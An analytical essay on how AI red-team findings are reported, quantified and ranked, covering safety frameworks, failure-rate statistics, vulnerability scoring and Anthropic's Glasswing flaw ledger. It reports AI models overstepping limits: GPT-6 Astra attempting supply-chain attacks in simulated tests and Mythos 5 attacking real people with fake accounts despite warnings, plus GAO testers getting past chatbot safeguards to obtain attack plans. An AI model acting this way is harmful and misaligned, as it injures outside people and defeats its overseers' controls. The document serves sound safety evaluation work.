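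The rules are also changing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, seemed close to the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. So the finding had consequences, but it arrived while OpenAI was still working out its response.

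*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead. A red teamer could hardly have estimated the overhead of that remedy.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework divides the work similarly. The February 2025 version required a safety case, a structured argument that risks were acceptably low, for any model that reached a critical capability level. A corporate governance body had to find the case adequate before the model's general release. The company listed three of its councils as examples of bodies that might review its plans, so a tester would still have had to find out which one did. In September 2025, the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

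### An official who signs for the risk

US federal agencies separate the tester from the decision-maker more sharply. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out the process in its guide SP 800-37. An assessor tests a computer system's security controls and reports which fall short. The system's owner writes a plan for dealing with the failures. An authorising official reads both documents, decides whether the agency can accept the remaining risk, and signs or refuses the authorisation. A representative may do the preparation, but the official must personally make the decision and sign it.

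This official typically controls the system's budget or runs the operation that depends on it, so they either have the cost figures or can demand them. The assessor can therefore concentrate on what's wrong with the system, knowing by name who has to weigh the findings.

NIST also requires more independence as the stakes rise. Agencies rate a system as low, moderate or high impact based on how much harm a security failure could do. Under SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls, and the baselines that accompany it, every system needs an assessment, but only moderate- and high-impact systems need independent assessors, who have no stake in building or running the system. High-impact systems also need penetration tests (simulated break-ins) by an independent team. Red team exercises are optional, and none of the three baselines includes them.

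Anthropic comes close to this arrangement in naming who decides, but its own staff write the assessment even for the most dangerous models, and it must bring in an outside reviewer only in limited circumstances. The two cases also differ in who would suffer from a failure, and no procedure removes that difference. An official who accepts a risk to an agency's payroll system answers to the agency that would be harmed, while an executive who accepts a small risk of catastrophe does so largely on behalf of strangers, and may tolerate less or more loss than they would.

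### A developer in a hurry and a developer with little will

You can't tell from a signature what the person signing wants. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, addresses this in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. He starts from a common model in which a developer will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. People who want more safety can then invent measures that achieve more for the same loss of usefulness, or persuade the developer to sacrifice more. The model assumes that the developer chooses the measures that add the most safety for the usefulness lost.

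That holds for what Shlegeris calls a "rushed reasonable developer", who shares the safety-minded person's beliefs and values but is under pressure, perhaps from a dangerous competitor a year behind. Suppose such a developer can delay by at most ten days. Access controls would take four days and remove 50 per cent of the expected harm. Better monitoring would take six days and remove another 30 per cent. Retraining the model would take all ten days and remove 40 per cent. A tester who knows these figures would recommend the first two measures, which together remove 80 per cent. Insisting on retraining would use up the same ten days and remove half as much harm.

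Cost-conscious advice is valuable here, and a tester who never offers it may lose the developer's attention. Shlegeris notes that staff at AI companies often complain that safety researchers make impractical suggestions. He also found that taking the company's point of view improved his own team's thinking.

In the other case, "limited political will", the developer cares much less about the risks, but safety-minded people have some influence over it, for instance because they are valuable employees who might leave. If they can bargain directly and choose what to ask for, ranking measures by cost still works, but they may ask for less than they could get. Suppose the developer would concede ten days under pressure, but the tester guesses that it will tolerate only four and asks for nothing beyond access controls. The tester gets 50 per cent instead of 80, and management may still try to reduce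 the four days to two.

Shlegeris argues that the model no longer holds when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer then chooses whatever satisfies them with the least effort. It might spend two days on a visible warning label that removes 1 per cent of the harm, and leave the access controls undone. Shlegeris worries about effort going into such "safety theater". The developer's choice of fixes may then depend less on how much work they take than on whether outsiders can understand a demand and check that it has been met, so a reproducible attack helps the tester more than a careful estimate of engineering time.

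He expects both situations to occur as AI becomes more dangerous, and admits that thinking like the company may have biased him towards what people with little influence can achieve. Red teamers inside a company are also tempted every day to think like the company.

How managers handled past findings is some evidence of whether they will weigh new ones. If they adopted the cheap, effective fixes and gave figures when they rejected the expensive ones, the company is probably reasonable and in a hurry. Its testers should report what they know about costs and suggest cheaper alternatives. If managers turned down cheap, effective fixes while paying for visible ones, testers should put the full finding and the full remedy on record before they mention anything cheaper. Testers should give the same estimate of how likely the problem is in both cases.

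### Signs that a chain is only formal

Timing is easiest to check. If the marketing department announced the launch date before the testers reported, or an executive approved a ninety-page assessment on the afternoon it arrived, the sign-off probably recorded a decision that somebody had already made. Risk acceptances that all use the same wording are another bad sign, especially when they cite "business need" without a figure.

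A perfect record of agreement is harder to interpret, because advisers whose recommendations are never rejected may be persuasive, or may have learned to recommend only what leadership will accept. Early drafts can show which, because in the second case they will be stronger than the final recommendations. Unused powers are also ambiguous. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report and hadn't done so. An outsider can learn very little from one such choice, but ten in a row would suggest that the power is mostly nominal.

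A compliance review may not catch any of this. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it followed its main procedures, but not what the outcomes were. The reviewer could confirm that experts wrote a draft, critics commented on it and executives approved it, even if everyone had known the answer from the start.

Thresholds that move as a model approaches them deserve particular attention. In version 3.4, Anthropic clarified that it wouldn't consider its threshold for dangerously automated AI research crossed if overall progress were constant or slowing, even if it estimated that advanced AI tools had made progress dramatically faster. The company's reason is plausible, since it is worried about runaway acceleration and a constant rate may simply continue. But the change also makes the threshold harder to reach while AI is doing more of the research. A tester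 should ask whether anyone recorded which pending decisions such a change would affect, and whether the company would have made the change if the threshold were still years away.

The easiest check is to ask the person who signed a risk acceptance what the finding was. A manager who actually weighed a 40 per cent success rate against a fix costing £15,000 a month will probably remember at least one of those figures.

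## How to report a worst case so that it can be weighed

A manager can only weigh the figures that testers supply, and a worst case alone doesn't include any. "The chatbot revealed a customer's address" could be the result of a tester's second attempt or fifty-thousandth. The worst result also tends to get worse the longer a red team looks, even if nobody changes the system, so a report has to state how much effort went into the search.

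### What repeated attempts can show

Suppose a chatbot reveals private data in 1 of every 10,000 attempts. If *p* is the chance of failure in one attempt, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A team that makes 1,000 attempts therefore has about a 9.5 per cent chance of finding the leak, while a team that makes 50,000 has about a 99.3 per cent chance. The first team will probably report that the chatbot keeps data private and the second that it leaks, although both tested the same chatbot. A manager who compared two suppliers on such reports might well buy from the one whose testers made fewer attempts.

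Testers who see no failures in 1,000 attempts can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true failure rate is below roughly 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a system would still pass 1,000 attempts in a row about 5 per cent of the time. As a rule of thumb, dividing three by the number of clean attempts gives roughly this upper limit.

At a million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.3 per cent means 3,000 failures daily, and even 1 in 10,000 means 100. Testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, and about three million to show that the chatbot fails less than once a day. Few red teams can run that many. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of its models, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

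The arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. If a tester writes ten prompts and runs each 100 times, the thousand results may contain little more information than ten would. If failure depends entirely on the prompt, ten prompts without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26 per cent among such prompts. A report should therefore give the number of different prompts or scenarios as well as the number of runs.

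Nobody can estimate the number of failures in ordinary use from the success rate of hostile tests without knowing how often users make such attempts. Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations is a hostile attempt like those in the test, and 40 per cent of such attempts succeed. A million conversations a day would then include 100 attempts and 40 successes. A reader who applied the 40 per cent to every conversation would expect 400,000 successes a day.

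The figure of 40 leaves out any failures in the other 999,900 conversations, because the test covered only hostile attempts. The company needs a random sample of real conversations to estimate those failures. The share of hostile attempts can also change quickly. If somebody posts the trick on a forum, there may be ten times as many attempts the next day, even though the success rate is unchanged.

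### Reasons for assuming the worst

Whether a low rate is reassuring depends on why the testers assumed the worst. Shlegeris has argued that people in AI safety often confuse several reasons for doing so, and that each calls for a different reply to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched.

If someone dismisses a worst case as far-fetched, the right reply is to state what it would cost an attacker to find it. Even if only a tiny share of possible inputs is dangerous, an attacker will look for exactly those inputs. If an automated attempt costs a penny, 50,000 attempts cost £500, and a failure that occurs once in 10,000 attempts is almost certain to turn up. An attacker who learns from each refusal will probably need fewer attempts. But each attempt becomes much more expensive if the company suspends an account after five suspicious messages.

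Chance failures are different because nobody is trying to cause them. Shlegeris gives the example of a training process that could produce many behaviours, most of them bad. The result will probably be bad, but if half of the possible behaviours were acceptable, there would be an even chance of getting an acceptable one. A refund agent that occasionally misreads an order number and pays the wrong customer also fails by chance. Its error rate multiplied by the number of uses is a fair estimate of the harm, and a tester who reported the worst conceivable month instead would be exaggerating.

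Some plans work only if a hundred separate things all go well. Shlegeris doesn't think it very likely that a terrorist will join the people labelling an AI's training data and poison it, but he thinks there are probably a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each independently had a 1 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 63 per cent. The same reasoning applies to both accidents and attacks. A red team can therefore honestly mark every finding "unlikely" and still report good grounds for alarm about the whole list, as long as it also gives an estimate for the list.

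Designers may also assume the worst for convenience. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although they know this is usually false, because a method that is secure under that assumption is also secure in easier conditions. Testers make a similar assumption when they switch off a product's outer safeguards to see what the model would do without them. This usefully tests one layer of protection, but it doesn't show how often the other layers fail.

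Shlegeris also argues that if extra safety work makes the most difference where the odds are about even, people who think disaster is unlikely should study cases worse than they expect, and people who think it almost certain should study better ones. This can guide the choice of tests but isn't evidence about their results. His last reason is that people tend to be too optimistic about their own plans. A tester can correct for this by raising a risk estimate, but should do it once and say so, or the manager may make the same correction again.

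### Rates from simulated attacks

In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a study that reports its effort unusually well. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) examined whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attack people outside its assigned task. A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that other people install. Such attacks had already occurred during cybersecurity tests, so the researchers wanted to know how often models would carry them out.

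The researchers used an AI model to write 100 scenarios, each a hard cybersecurity challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet appeared to be reachable. Other AI models simulated GPT-6 Astra's entire environment, so no attack reached a real person. Each scenario was run five times, for up to 200 turns per run. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29 per cent of the runs, compared with 6 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the still earlier GPT-5.5.

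A reader can reasonably conclude that GPT-6 Astra does this more often than GPT-5.6 Sol under these conditions. The evidence about GPT-5.5 is weaker because it comes from a smaller set of scenarios. Even 50 independent runs without this behaviour would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 6 per cent, the rate Sol showed.

The study also tested a simple remedy. The researchers took the ten scenarios that had most often provoked misbehaviour from GPT-6 Astra in early testing and added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The most severe behaviour fell from 26 of 50 runs (52 per cent) to 4 of 49 (8 per cent). With so few runs, the true rate after the change could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 per cent, and the range should be wider still because the runs share ten scenarios, but chance can't plausibly explain a fall that large. An engineer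 can add the sentence in a minute, but a manager who relied on it alone would be accepting a sizeable remaining risk.

Nobody can turn the 29 per cent into a rate for public use. The researchers had disabled the filters OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity, which they say would probably have stopped much of it. Some runs reached the turn limit while the model was still trying to create a fake account, so longer runs might have produced more attacks. GPT-6 Astra sometimes wrote that an attack was justified because its surroundings were simulated, which may have raised the rate. These factors bias the rate in different directions, and the study cannot measure their net effect.

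In the ten most provocative scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission for a specific action in 82 per cent of runs. It always received the same automated message telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and it treated this as approval in 44 per cent of runs. A company might see fewer attacks if its staff actually answer such requests. Leaving agents running overnight with an automatic reply would match the test conditions quite closely.

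One objection is that the model may have known it was in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined a July incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people during an AISI test. The model submitted a malicious code change and created fake accounts to pressure the software's maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test conditions as "deliberately permissive", with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. Mythos 5 had wrongly described its targets as part of the exercise.

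The researchers reconstructed the situation in a simulation and edited the summary of earlier work that the model reads when it resumes a long task. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. Mythos 5 continued its attack in every run they observed, even when it said, if asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

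Testers have good reason to report whether they asked a model what it would do or gave it the chance to do it, since the two methods can give opposite results. Järviniemi and colleagues also recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 said this when it wasn't in one. That seems right for deciding whether a problem exists, but it doesn't make the rate of bad behaviour in simulations a good estimate of the real rate.

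### Four covert tests of chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates on behalf of Congress. Its *Artificial Intelligence* describes four covert tests from spring 2026, one each on Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. GAO investigators posed as ordinary users and tried to get help with planning a violent attack. Two of the tests concerned an attack meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two concerned an attack on the electrical grid.

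Each platform produced feasible plans in less than 12 hours. Every platform's safeguards responded at some point, for instance by refusing a request or suspending an account, but the investigators still got what they wanted. GAO then checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

One success proves that something can happen but is little guide to how often, because an attempt with a 5 per cent chance of success still succeeds one time in twenty. GAO's result for any single platform is therefore compatible with a very wide range of rates. The four results together narrow that range. If the average chance of success had been below about 47 per cent, four successes out of four would have occurred less than 5 per cent of the time. This assumes that the tests were independent, though the same investigators may have improved with practice.

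It also matters that GAO limited its effort in advance. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the investigators had decided to stop after 24 working hours without a feasible result. None of the tests took half that long. A reader can conclude that in spring 2026 a team like GAO's had a good chance of getting past a leading chatbot's safeguards within two days' work. It is less clear how well a real novice would have done, because an investigator posing as a beginner may still be skilled.

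The companies counted the same conversations differently from GAO. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one company classed a third of its answers to more than 300 prompts as benign and a third as refusals, and said others steered the user towards something less harmful. According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and judged that three fell short of its current policy. That is a failure rate of 0.9 per cent per response, but GAO made one attempt on each platform to get an attack plan, and every attempt succeeded.

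Both the success rate per attempt and the rate per response can be correct. An attacker cares about the whole conversation, since 322 acceptable answers don't undo a usable plan, whereas an engineer improving a filter needs to know which three responses got through. A report on a persistent attacker should therefore give the rate for the complete attempt first, then the rate per response.

Nobody can use GAO's tests to rank the four products, because GAO anonymised the results and gave different platforms different scenarios. The tests also don't show how many users attempt such things, or how the products would perform now. All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the tests, but only repeating the tests could confirm this.

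The marginal risk is also uncertain. GAO acknowledged that the information wasn't new and said the chatbots contributed by assembling it within hours instead of weeks or months. If that is right, they add danger mainly by reducing the time and skill needed. GAO could measure this reduction by giving similar people the same task with only a search engine and comparing the results.

A company deciding whether to add safeguards can learn from GAO that its existing ones are not enough to stop a patient attacker. To learn whether a particular change helps, it needs something closer to AISI's matched runs with and without an extra sentence.

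### Scoring what an attack takes

Computer security has a standard way to score attack cost. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls, comes with a manual that tells evaluators to score an attack on five factors and add up the points. More points mean a harder attack. Version 3.1 of the manual includes these values:

| What the attacker needs | Easiest | In between | Hardest |
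|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | Up to a day: 0 | Up to a month: 4 | Over six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layperson: 0 | Expert: 6 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Sensitive: 7 | Critical: 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited: 0 | Moderate: 4 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 | Several custom-built tools: 9 |

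A total of up to 9 points means an attacker with basic abilities could succeed. An attack that scores 10 to 13 needs an "enhanced-basic" attacker, 14 to 19 a moderate one, and 20 to 24 a high one. A score of 25 or more is beyond even the high level. If a manufacturer says its product resists moderate attackers and the evaluators find a workable attack that scores 19 or less, the product fails, and the evaluators don't have to guess how many attackers will come.

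Attacks with similar totals can differ in important ways. An attack that takes a layperson six months scores 17. One that takes experts in several fields a week, using sensitive documents about the design, scores 1 + 8 + 7 = 16. Both need a moderate attacker, but a company might stop the first by limiting how many attempts an account can make and the second by controlling who sees the documents. So an AI red team should report the five parts along with the total.

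Smart-card evaluators also score finding an attack separately from repeating it. This distinction matters even more for chatbots. An expert might need three weeks to find a wording that works, but once the expert posts it online, anyone can paste it in within a minute. A report that gives only the three weeks understates how dangerous the weakness will be after the wording leaks.

AI can lower the scores too. An attack that takes an expert a month scores 10 (4 for the time and 6 for the expertise), but it scores 0 if an AI agent lets a layperson carry it out in a day. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports an example from AISI, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts without human help. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

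Those figures are well worth reporting, but they describe the best run, not a typical one. Twelve successes out of twelve are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent. No security team was watching the network, and Thesis9 mentions a setup error that gave the model a head start. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect performance in public use. The $50 therefore leaves out what could be an outside attacker's largest cost, getting hold of such a model without its safeguards.

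### A one-page finding

The online shop's refund agent can serve as an example again. Suppose the red teamer follows up the first successful trick with a more careful test. The report to the head of customer service could look like this, with the full log attached:

| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| Result | The agent refunds customers who falsely say that a parcel arrived broken and that staff promised the money. The largest payment was £200, the agent's limit. |
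| Attempts | 200 conversations: 20 different wordings, ten runs of each. The log includes every failure. |
| Rate | 80 of 200 conversations led to a refund (40 per cent). The best wording worked nine times out of ten and the worst never did. |
| Attack cost | Ten minutes, one customer account and a web browser. The attacker needs no expertise or inside knowledge. Finding the first wording that worked took about an hour. |
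| Conditions | A test copy of the agent with the same model and instructions as the live one. Messages in English. The fraud department's account checks were off. |
| Confidence | Very high that the weakness exists, since anyone can rerun the log. Moderate that the rate for similar wordings lies between 25 and 55 per cent. |
| Not tested | The live account checks, repeated claims from one account, scripted claims from many accounts, other languages, and mistakes with honest customers. |

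The red teamer based the range in the confidence row on the differences between the 20 wordings, because ten runs of one wording reveal little about how another will perform. This makes the range wider than the 33 to 47 per cent that 200 independent conversations would give. The red teamer leaves the fraud department to estimate the monthly chance of an organised attack, and the department should look first at the untested account checks.

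After the engineers change the agent, they can rerun all 200 conversations to see whether it now refuses them. But they may have built the fix around those 20 wordings, so the red teamer should write 20 new ones. Even if none of the new wordings works, as many as 14 per cent of similar wordings could still get a refund.

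## How to rank findings when not everything can be fixed

If the online shop's red team writes up every weakness as carefully as it did the refund trick, the shop may soon have forty such reports and only enough engineers to deal with ten. Computer security teams have faced this kind of shortage for decades. Many began by ranking flaws by severity alone, and found that engineers often ended up fixing the wrong ones first.

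### What a CVSS score measures

Most publicly known software flaws have an identifier in a catalogue called CVE, and security staff call the flaws "CVEs". Many also have a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which belongs to FIRST, an international association of security teams. A score of 9 or more is critical, 7 to 8.9 high, and 4 to 6.9 medium.

People usually quote the Base score, which combines how hard the flaw is to exploit, such as whether the attacker needs a password, with how much damage a successful attack would do to the system and its data. A section heading in FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) reads "CVSS Base Score (CVSS-B) Measures Severity, not Risk", and FIRST used almost the same words in the guide to version 3.1. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, Base scores describe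 the worst case without reference to any particular system. A Base score is therefore much like a red team's worst-case finding, and readers can misuse it in the same way.

Two more groups of values adjust the score. Threat values record whether attackers are already using the flaw or have working code for it. Environmental values record which safeguards protect the system and how much the organisation depends on it. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, notes that only the organisations running the software can supply these values. FIRST explains in the specification that if an organisation leaves them blank, the formula assumes the highest severity.

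Suppose a flaw in a file server has a Base score of 9.8. One hospital keeps patient records on the server and connects it to the internet, while another runs the same server software on an isolated training machine. Both see 9.8 until they fill in the other values. Filling them in only gives a better measure of severity, since a score of 8 doesn't mean twice the probability or twice the loss of a score of 4.

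### EPSS and SSVC

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also runs, supplies the missing probability. It is a statistical model trained on records of past attacks. Every day, it estimates the chance that attackers will exploit each published CVE within the next 30 days, using facts such as the flaw's age, the software's maker and whether anyone has released attack code. A 30-day chance of 3 per cent, if it stayed constant, would come to about 31 per cent over a year.

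An EPSS score gives the chance of an attack somewhere in the world, so the hospital with the isolated machine has to adjust it downwards. EPSS also covers only published flaws, so a red team that has just discovered a new one won't find a score for it. Vijayan's *CVSS 4.0 Offers Significantly More Patching Context* quotes an expert who would still rather set priorities by EPSS and the US government's list of exploited flaws than by severity alone.

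Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, uses a decision tree instead of a score. For an organisation running the software, the questions in the tree are whether attackers are using the flaw, how exposed the system is, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and how badly a failure would hurt people and the organisation's work. The answers lead to one of four instructions: defer, fix at the next scheduled update, fix before the next scheduled update, or fix immediately.

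Both hospitals can use the same public record to answer the questions about attackers and automation. The hospital with the patient records will probably reach "immediately" if attackers are using the flaw, and the other may reach "scheduled", even though they agree about the flaw itself. The software's makers have a separate tree, because writing a patch is a different decision from installing one.

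| Input | Who usually has it | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker could do with the flaw | Finder | CVSS Base, SSVC |
| What the attack takes, and whether a script could do it | Finder | CVSS Base, SSVC |
| Whether attackers are using the flaw | Public monitoring and the owner's logs | CVSS Threat, EPSS, SSVC |
| How exposed the system is and what else protects it | Owner | CVSS Environmental, SSVC |
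| What a failure would cost | Owner | CVSS Environmental and SSVC, as broad grades |
| What the fix would cost | Owner | None of the three, in their standard form |

The Common Criteria's points for the effort an attack takes belong in the second row. The largest gap is in the last row. CVSS has an optional field for the effort of responding to a flaw, but that field doesn't change the score, so an organisation has to factor in the cost of the remedy separately.

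### Three findings

Suppose a company has three findings, and that each fix would remove the whole risk.

| Finding | Severity | Chance per year | Loss | Expected loss per year | Cost of fix | Loss avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Critical | 0.1% | $10 million | $10,000 | $100,000 | 0.1 |
| B | Medium | 30% | $200,000 | $60,000 | $5,000 | 12 |
| C | High | 5% | $2 million | $100,000 | $40,000 | 2.5 |

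The findings rank A, C, B by severity but B, C, A by loss avoided per dollar. A company that worked down the severity list would spend its first $100,000 avoiding $10,000 of expected loss, and would leave the medium-severity finding that costs $5,000 to fix until last.

Whether a fix pays for itself also depends on the period. Over ten years, the fix for A would avoid $100,000, just enough to cover its cost, if the system lasts that long and the risk doesn't change. The ranking would stay the same because the other two figures would also grow tenfold.

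These probabilities are estimates, so the company should check how wrong they would have to be to change its decision. B stays ahead of C unless B's true probability is below 6.25 per cent, about a fifth of the estimate. Fixing C pays for itself within a year only if C's probability is above 2 per cent. The estimate of 5 per cent could easily be off by that much, so another day of testing or a look through the logs would help most with C. A's probability would have to reach 1 per cent, ten times the estimate, to change the decision. Even that margin may be too small, because an estimate of one in a thousand rarely rests on much evidence, and the company may never have seen a comparable failure.

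### When the arithmetic should not decide

The $10 million for finding A may be only the company's own loss. If the same failure would also cost its customers $500 million, the expected loss is $510,000 a year and the fix avoids $5.10 in losses for each dollar spent, which moves A ahead of C. Checking the arithmetic won't reveal that the customers' losses are missing, so the person who checks the ranking should also ask whose losses the table includes.

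Findings can also depend on each other. Attackers often use a modest flaw to get inside and a worse one to do the damage. If leaving B open raised the chance of A from 0.1 to 2 per cent, fixing B would avoid a further $190,000 a year. Ranking each finding separately would leave out this benefit. The red team is well placed to point out such links because it may have combined the same flaws in its own attack.

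Ranking findings by average loss is harder to justify when the harm is irreversible. Averages make sense for refund fraud because the shop survives a bad month and can learn from it and change its rules. But a company can't take back stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) once copies have spread, and nobody can compensate people who have died.

Multiplying probability by harm stops being useful when nobody can put an upper limit on the harm. Suppose an AI model might help someone start an epidemic that costs $1 trillion. No red team could tell whether the chance of this is one in ten million a year or one in a million. If it is one in ten million, the expected loss is $100,000 a year, and a $100,000 safeguard breaks even. If it is one in a million, the expected loss is $1 million, and the same safeguard returns ten times its cost.

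A company can instead set a maximum acceptable probability of a harm in advance and hold to it whatever the cost of the fix. Aviation regulators, for example, require that a failure that would destroy an airliner happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Aircraft engineers can support such a figure with decades of data on parts, but AI developers mostly lack comparable data, so for the worst harms they may have to remove the capability or restrict who can use it.

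This exception is open to abuse, since a determined tester can connect almost any finding to a catastrophe. Anyone who wants to exempt a finding from the ranking should describe the steps that lead to the irreversible harm and say which step the flaw makes easier. An offensive joke from a chatbot, for example, would not qualify for the exception.

### More than 100,000 flaws in 2026

AI has made ranking much more urgent because it finds flaws faster than people can fix them. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to searches with AI. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) found that severe flaws had also increased, with notable organisations disclosing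 about 1,300 high and critical ones in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic's Mythos model.

According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of flaws, and that share has stayed stable. A team that chose flaws at random would fix about 70 for every one that attackers exploit. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, concludes that security teams need data on exploitation, exposure and business impact to set priorities.

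Because the total doubled, a stable share still means about twice as many exploited flaws, roughly 1,400 compared with 670 the year before. The number also varies widely by source. Google separately counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of the year, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Both counts miss attacks that nobody noticed, and attackers will exploit some of this year's flaws later.

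### Anthropic's public ledger

The best-documented part of the flood comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April to find flaws in important software with its Mythos model. Anthropic reports many of the flaws in open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, to the maintainers who look after it, often as volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals and a ledger of individual findings. These were the figures on 2 November:

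| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws that Anthropic's models produced | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Reviewed candidates that the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers have patched | 629 |

Patrick Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) reports fewer fixes, with only 217 findings marked "fixed" in the ledger. Garrity called the result "a staggering failure". Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) adds that the ledger held 4,866 more findings that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of the reported flaws.

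Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sets of figures and found that Garrity had used a narrower category. Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. That is about 12 per cent, which is still low. But more than 60 per cent of the ledger's entries were under eight weeks old, and Anthropic's policy gave maintainers 90 days. The ledger had grown from 2,736 entries to 7,349 between 8 September and 2 November. The age of the reports doesn't fully explain the low rate, because the number marked "fixed" rose by only 15 in those weeks while some 2,000 older entries remained open.

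The ledger contained more than 1,600 duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. Garrity also misread these, taking them as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the same flaws first. They show that Anthropic's sorting was poor, and are little evidence of what rival finders were doing.

Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared on 11 November, and its policy announcement five days later didn't mention VulnCheck. It had already explained the backlog in October, writing in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it was short of people to validate the findings. Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain the sharp tone but doesn't make its numbers wrong.

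Attackers had exploited two of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, compared with about six expected at the general rate. Garrity treats this as evidence that the flaws are less dangerous than Anthropic suggested. It may be, but the count could also be low because maintainers patched flaws before attackers learned of them, which is the purpose of the project.

### What a finder owes to people who cannot fix everything

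A company's red team and the managers who read its reports have the same employer, which can hire another engineer. An open-source maintainer has no such employer and didn't ask for the search. Each report takes up the maintainer's time, even if it turns out to be wrong.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November, the curl project had published 34 of them and assessed 25. It rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. If each assessment took two hours, the project spent 50 hours to learn of six minor flaws. In late October, curl stopped accepting private reports of low and medium severity because of the "avalanche" of reports from all sources, and now takes them only as public issues.

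Anthropic's figure of 94.2 per cent for true positives, meaning candidates that turn out to be real flaws, covers only the candidates that outside firms reviewed. VulnCheck uses the curl results to question that figure, but it also links the curl reports to a scanner whose findings skip that review. The rate also includes real flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the affected code, so a true positive may not be worth an engineer's time.

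A finder should therefore check a result before sending it, and include steps that reproduce it. Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk. At two hours each, checking them would take nearly 10,000 hours, more than five years of full-time work. This is fair to the maintainers because they agreed to it, but they still have as much work to do. Cornelißen's much smaller project checks every finding first. It has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, which have fixed 80 per cent of them. The two programmes search different software, so comparing them is only weak evidence that checking first leads to more fixes.

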